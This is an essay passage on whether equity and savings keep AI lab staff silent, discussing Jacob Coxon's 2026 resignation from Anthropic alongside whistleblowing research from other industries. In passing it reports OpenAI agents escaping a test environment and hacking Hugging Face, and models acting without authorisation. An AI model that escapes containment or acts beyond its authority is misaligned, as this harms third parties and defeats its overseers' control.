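Holly Elmore, who founded Pause AI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, thinks people should refuse these jobs altogether. She argued that one worried employee can't change a company of a thousand people, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". In her view, the greater harm is that people stay silent because they have signed confidentiality agreements, want the labs to hire them, or defer to friends who work there. She called Carlsmith a "sellout" when he announced his move, according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a magazine interview with her. She later told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

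Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to her 2025 post that the people he knew had not inevitably become corrupt. He added that working at a lab can give someone the knowledge and standing to speak about AI with more authority. Kokotajlo is one counterexample to the claim that everyone gives in. But people who quietly changed their minds are much harder to count than those who resigned in public, so a few admirable cases can't show that the risk is small.

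Elmore and Thomas both think that social surroundings have a strong influence, but Thomas sees this as a reason to worry less about equity, while Elmore sees it as a reason to stay away from the lab. If she is right, savings and donation pledges don't address the main problem. Turning down the shares or taking cash instead would avoid only the conflict over equity, while refusing the job would also avoid the influence of colleagues. For people who think they can do useful safety work at a lab, refusing means giving up the chance to do it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable the work is, which Elmore and her critics also dispute.

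Refusing the job also means forgoing a quick way to build savings, though how quick depends on whether staff can sell their shares. Under the estimate in the discussion of Scholl's proposal, a mid-level employee with total pay of $850,000 would get about $280,000 of it in cash. If that leaves $16,000 a month after tax, a person who spends $12,000 a month saves $48,000 a year, or four months of runway, while a person who spends $8,000 saves $96,000, or a year of runway.

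Equity adds far more to the runway once staff can sell it. If a year's vested shares bring in $300,000 after tax, they cover another 25 months of expenses at $12,000 a month. So refusing equity, with nothing in its place, would remove the conflict of interest but make it slower to save enough to leave. Cash of the same value, paid as the work is done, would build the runway without giving the employee a stake in the share price, but only the company can offer it.

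## Jacob Coxon's resignation and whether money keeps staff silent, 2026

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he noted that he would gain by staying at least until his first shares vested. Jacob Coxon, who joined in 2026, quit two months before his first shares were due to vest.

Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and can improve itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but felt they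 must reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon was leaving the industry.

The next day, Coxon gave an interview about his equity. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff there must stay for six before any stock vests. He still had equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models.

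### What the lost shares say about the warning

Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He was answering a common suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised much of his post but thought that giving up the shares protected him from a charge of hypocrisy, because nobody could say he stood to make millions from Anthropic's listing while telling others to stop.

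How much he gave up is unknown. Suppose his grant was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, with nothing vesting in the first six months. He would have earned $500,000 by staying two more months, but the other $3.5 million would have taken until 2030. The $500,000 would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's listing on the 19th, so he might soon have been able to spend it or give it away. But he would have spent those two months helping to build models he considered dangerous, and afterwards he could not have said that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price.

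Coxon's OpenAI equity makes his sacrifice harder to judge. Andrew Ho had about $700,000 in vested OpenAI shares after eight months at the company, and Coxon had worked there roughly four times as long. Coxon's grant may have been smaller, and he may not have been able to sell any of it, but he could well have been rich before he joined Anthropic. He could also criticise OpenAI without expecting to lose what he had earned there, because the company had promised in 2024 not to cancel former staff's vested units.

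Coxon is unlikely to have criticized OpenAI's main rival to raise the value of his remaining OpenAI shares, because he also attacked OpenAI and wants governments to slow both companies down, which would probably lower that value. Giving up shares doesn't rule out other motives, such as a wish for attention or a role in politics, but there is no particular reason to think either moved him.

Coxon's sacrifice is fairly good evidence that he meant what he said, since someone who thought the danger trivial would be unlikely to give up much money over it. It is weak evidence that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. His post reported that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and after three years among them he was well placed to know what they believe. He also forecast that AI really could do this, but his finances have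 no bearing on whether that forecast is correct.

Other people's estimates vary but are more useful here. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

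The lost shares did not bring Coxon his audience either. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and he disclosed the details of his equity only the next day. Forlini suggested other reasons for the attention, including public alarm after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Losing the shares may have persuaded some journalists to take him more seriously once they noticed him.

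### The complaint that he named no wrongdoing

Forlini objected that the post was vague. Coxon named no project that a company should shut down, published no emails or screenshots, and proposed no law. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed only what was already public.

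Krietzberg's description seems accurate. Coxon had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he may have had no secret misconduct to reveal. He objected to the companies competing to build more and more capable systems, which they do openly, so documents would add little to that complaint. But he also said that neither company was acting responsibly, and readers have little except his judgement to tell them which decisions were irresponsible. Having no Anthropic shares helps him most on this claim, which is also the one outsiders are least able to check.

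By November, Coxon had at least answered the charge that he proposed nothing. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) described a talk at Stanford in which he called for a rule limiting the training of new models to 5% of AI computing power. An international agency would enforce it by monitoring chips. He also said that the labs give only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving en masse. But a researcher may have little chance to observe what executives privately intend, even after three years at two of the labs.

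### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger replied to Coxon the day after the resignation, writing, "Jacob is correct here." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. Both men were Anthropic employees when they posted, and press coverage over the following days still described them as employees.

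They presumably hold Anthropic equity, like nearly everyone there. If so, it did not stop them from saying publicly, ten weeks before the listing, that the company had no plan for the problem it was founded to solve. Their agreement also supports Coxon's report about what lab staff believe more strongly than anything he gave up, because they are more senior and know more about the company's safety work. But they confirmed a general danger that Anthropic's executives also acknowledge, and neither accused the company of breaking a rule or deceiving anyone. Their posts therefore don't show that an employee with shares would be as willing to reveal something that damaged Anthropic in particular.

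The two of them give someone deciding whether to resign a reason to stay. They warned the public and kept doing safety work, with access to models and colleagues that Coxon no longer has. There are also signs that employees can change what a company does. In July more than 1,300 staff at several frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response to staff concern, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Huamani's account mentions only a pause in some evaluations. By late August, however, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

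A dispute at OpenAI offers a clearer example. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* on 1 October that Brockman was withdrawing his support after an intense backlash. A day later, Lovely (2026) used internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* to describe how staff had prevailed over him, presumably in the same dispute. Getting a company to abandon a model that it expects to earn billions would be much harder than getting its president to back down over a donation.

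People who advise against lab jobs doubt that insiders will be able to warn others when it matters. Companies worry about leaks and will probably reserve the most sensitive information for senior researchers, so a new recruit may never see it. An insider who speaks out may keep their job but lose access to sensitive work, so they may get only one chance to warn the public. This gives insiders a reason to wait for better evidence, and they may wait too long. The danger may also grow gradually, without any single document that would convince an outsider.

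Seniority clearly affects how freely staff can speak. Hubinger leads a research area, and a company would find it awkward to sideline him for an opinion. A junior employee has less protection, and even a mild penalty could limit what they can say. Before Coxon's resignation, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that they expected staff who called the whole industry reckless in interviews to lose permission to give them, and that an employer might dismiss staff who continued anyway. An Anthropic researcher in the same discussion favoured a moratorium lasting decades and regularly said so inside the company. They had not suffered socially for it, but didn't expect other labs to be as tolerant.

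Companies may also respond to outspoken staff by telling them less. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Ronghuo Zheng suggesting that the very large payments regulators sometimes make to whistleblowers can discourage communication inside a firm, and so reduce reporting or delay repairs. Savings are not a reward for reporting, but executives might become similarly cautious about what they shared if many lab employees could easily afford to go public.

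Coxon's case somewhat qualifies the claim that an alarm works only once. He was due to testify before New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). In November he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford. He can repeat his warning as often as people will listen, but he can't learn anything new from inside Anthropic, and what he knows will soon be out of date. He told the Stanford audience that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

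Having some employees leave and others stay may work better than either does alone. Coxon's post prompted Hubinger and Marks to say what they might otherwise have said to a much smaller audience, and Forlini thought Hubinger's quick agreement had helped the warning spread. If Coxon is right that the labs fear a mass exodus, employees who stay also have more influence when their managers know they can afford to leave, so runway is useful even to someone who never resigns.

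This influence depends on the companies needing their staff. Just after resigning from a frontier lab, Coxon told students with technical skills that they had about a year left to contribute at one before AI took over the work of improving itself. If he is roughly right, threats to resign will soon count for less, and junior employees who plan to wait until they are senior enough to have influence may wait too long.

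### Departures after vesting, and departures about money

Most researchers who have resigned over safety did so under easier conditions than Coxon. Axios noted that others, particularly at Google, had left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If so, equity may delay resignations more often than it prevents them. But these researchers may simply have taken years to become worried, and nobody has published the vesting dates that would show which explanation is right.

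Roytburg reported that Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, felt he had to go after concluding that the AI labs were tremendously overvalued. Someone who expects the share price to halve has much less reason to stay for unvested equity. A fall in AI share prices might therefore free more people to leave than saving money would, although it would also shrink the savings of those who had kept their shares.

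### Evidence from other industries

A few well-known resignations cannot show how money affects lab staff in general, because employees who stayed silent for financial reasons rarely say so. Economists and accounting researchers have studied the question with much larger samples in other industries.

The research closest to the advice about runway concerns unemployment benefits. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose sharply, which meant they would lose less income if they were fired for complaining. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Benefits usually change for reasons unrelated to conditions at any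 one workplace, so this is fairly good evidence that the financial cushion itself led people to speak.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *The Value of Outside Options Amid the Threat of Retaliation*, studied sexual harassment charges filed with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They found that the share of charges the commission judged to have merit rose when jobs were scarce or unemployment benefits fell, as would be expected if people who fear losing their income report only the strongest cases. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the increase at more than 30% after North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance programme by 50%. They inferred that many victims with weaker or less well documented cases had stopped coming forward.

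Rewards also affect behaviour. The US False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against the government, and some appeals-court decisions have made it more generous. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that these decisions led to more lawsuits and that a larger percentage of suits ended in a settlement. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by the same researchers, puts the reward a whistleblower can expect at about $140,000. A lab employee who spends $12,000 a month could live on that for less than a year.

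*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options granted to ordinary employees at companies that had allegedly published false accounts. Shares usually fall when a fraud comes to light, so employees with stock options lose money if someone reports it. The sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation over accounts from 1996 to 2011, according to Fortune (2017). From the start of the violation until its discovery, these firms granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of all shares outstanding, compared with 1.62% at similar firms without violations. Misreporting firms that avoided whistleblowing allegations granted 2.44% during the violation, compared with 1.37% at those that faced such allegations.

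The numbers fit the theory that options buy silence, but do not establish it. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. One is that companies short of cash may both misstate their accounts and give staff options in place of higher salaries. Companies choose the size of their option grants, unlike changes in unemployment benefits, so grant size may reflect many other things about the company.

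### How far the findings apply to lab researchers

The studies of unemployment benefits support keeping some runway. For the people they studied, a few hundred dollars a week made the difference in whether they spoke up. Some lab employees are in a similar position, especially recent graduates with debts, or people who spend everything they earn in an expensive city. But an employee with $480,000 in savings can already pay the bills for years, and the studies give no reason to think another $100,000 would make them braver. The studies also measured complaints to an agency that could punish an employer, whereas much of what worries lab staff is legal, and no agency has clear authority over it.

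The options study concerns a loss much more like the one lab staff face, and if its findings are right, the effect could be stronger at a company where a typical employee holds millions of dollars in stock. But the employees in that study knew something that would probably have made the share price fall sharply. Coxon told more than 100 million people that Anthropic was gambling with their lives, two senior colleagues largely agreed, and investors still paid $83 a share ten weeks later. An employee who warns about extinction in general terms apparently costs their colleagues little. Equity is more likely to keep people quiet about a specific failure, such as a falsified safety test, because revealing it could reduce the value of all their colleagues' shares. None of the public resignations has involved such a revelation, so they cannot show whether equity would prevent one.

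### Obstacles that savings do not remove

Confidentiality agreements still bind employees who can afford to leave. Savings can pay for a lawyer to explain what an agreement covers, but a former employee who publishes internal documents may face a claim larger than their savings. The agreements also push people towards general warnings like the one critics found unsatisfying in Coxon's case, although it is not known whether his own obligations kept him from saying more.

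Some employees keep quiet because they doubt that anyone will act. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that workers are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or unsure whether the regulator would investigate a tip. An AI researcher has even more reason for doubt, since there may be no obvious agency to report to.

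For foreign staff, immigration rules can matter more than money. The United States currently gives people on H-1B and several other employer-sponsored visas a grace period after they resign or are dismissed, which lasts up to 60 days or until their authorised stay expires, whichever comes first. Within that time they must normally find another sponsor, apply for a different immigration status, or leave the country, even if they have 40 months of runway. The quickest way to find a sponsor may be to join another AI company, which doesn't help someone who wants to leave the industry, and a person who plans to write or campaign independently may have no sponsor at all. Staff on these visas would do better to see an immigration lawyer and arrange their next job before resigning than to save for another year.

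People who resign can also lose friends. Many lab employees work long hours among people who share their interests and their worries about AI, and those who stay may take a public resignation as an accusation. Coxon's experience may make this risk look smaller than it is, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and two of its senior researchers took his side within about a day.
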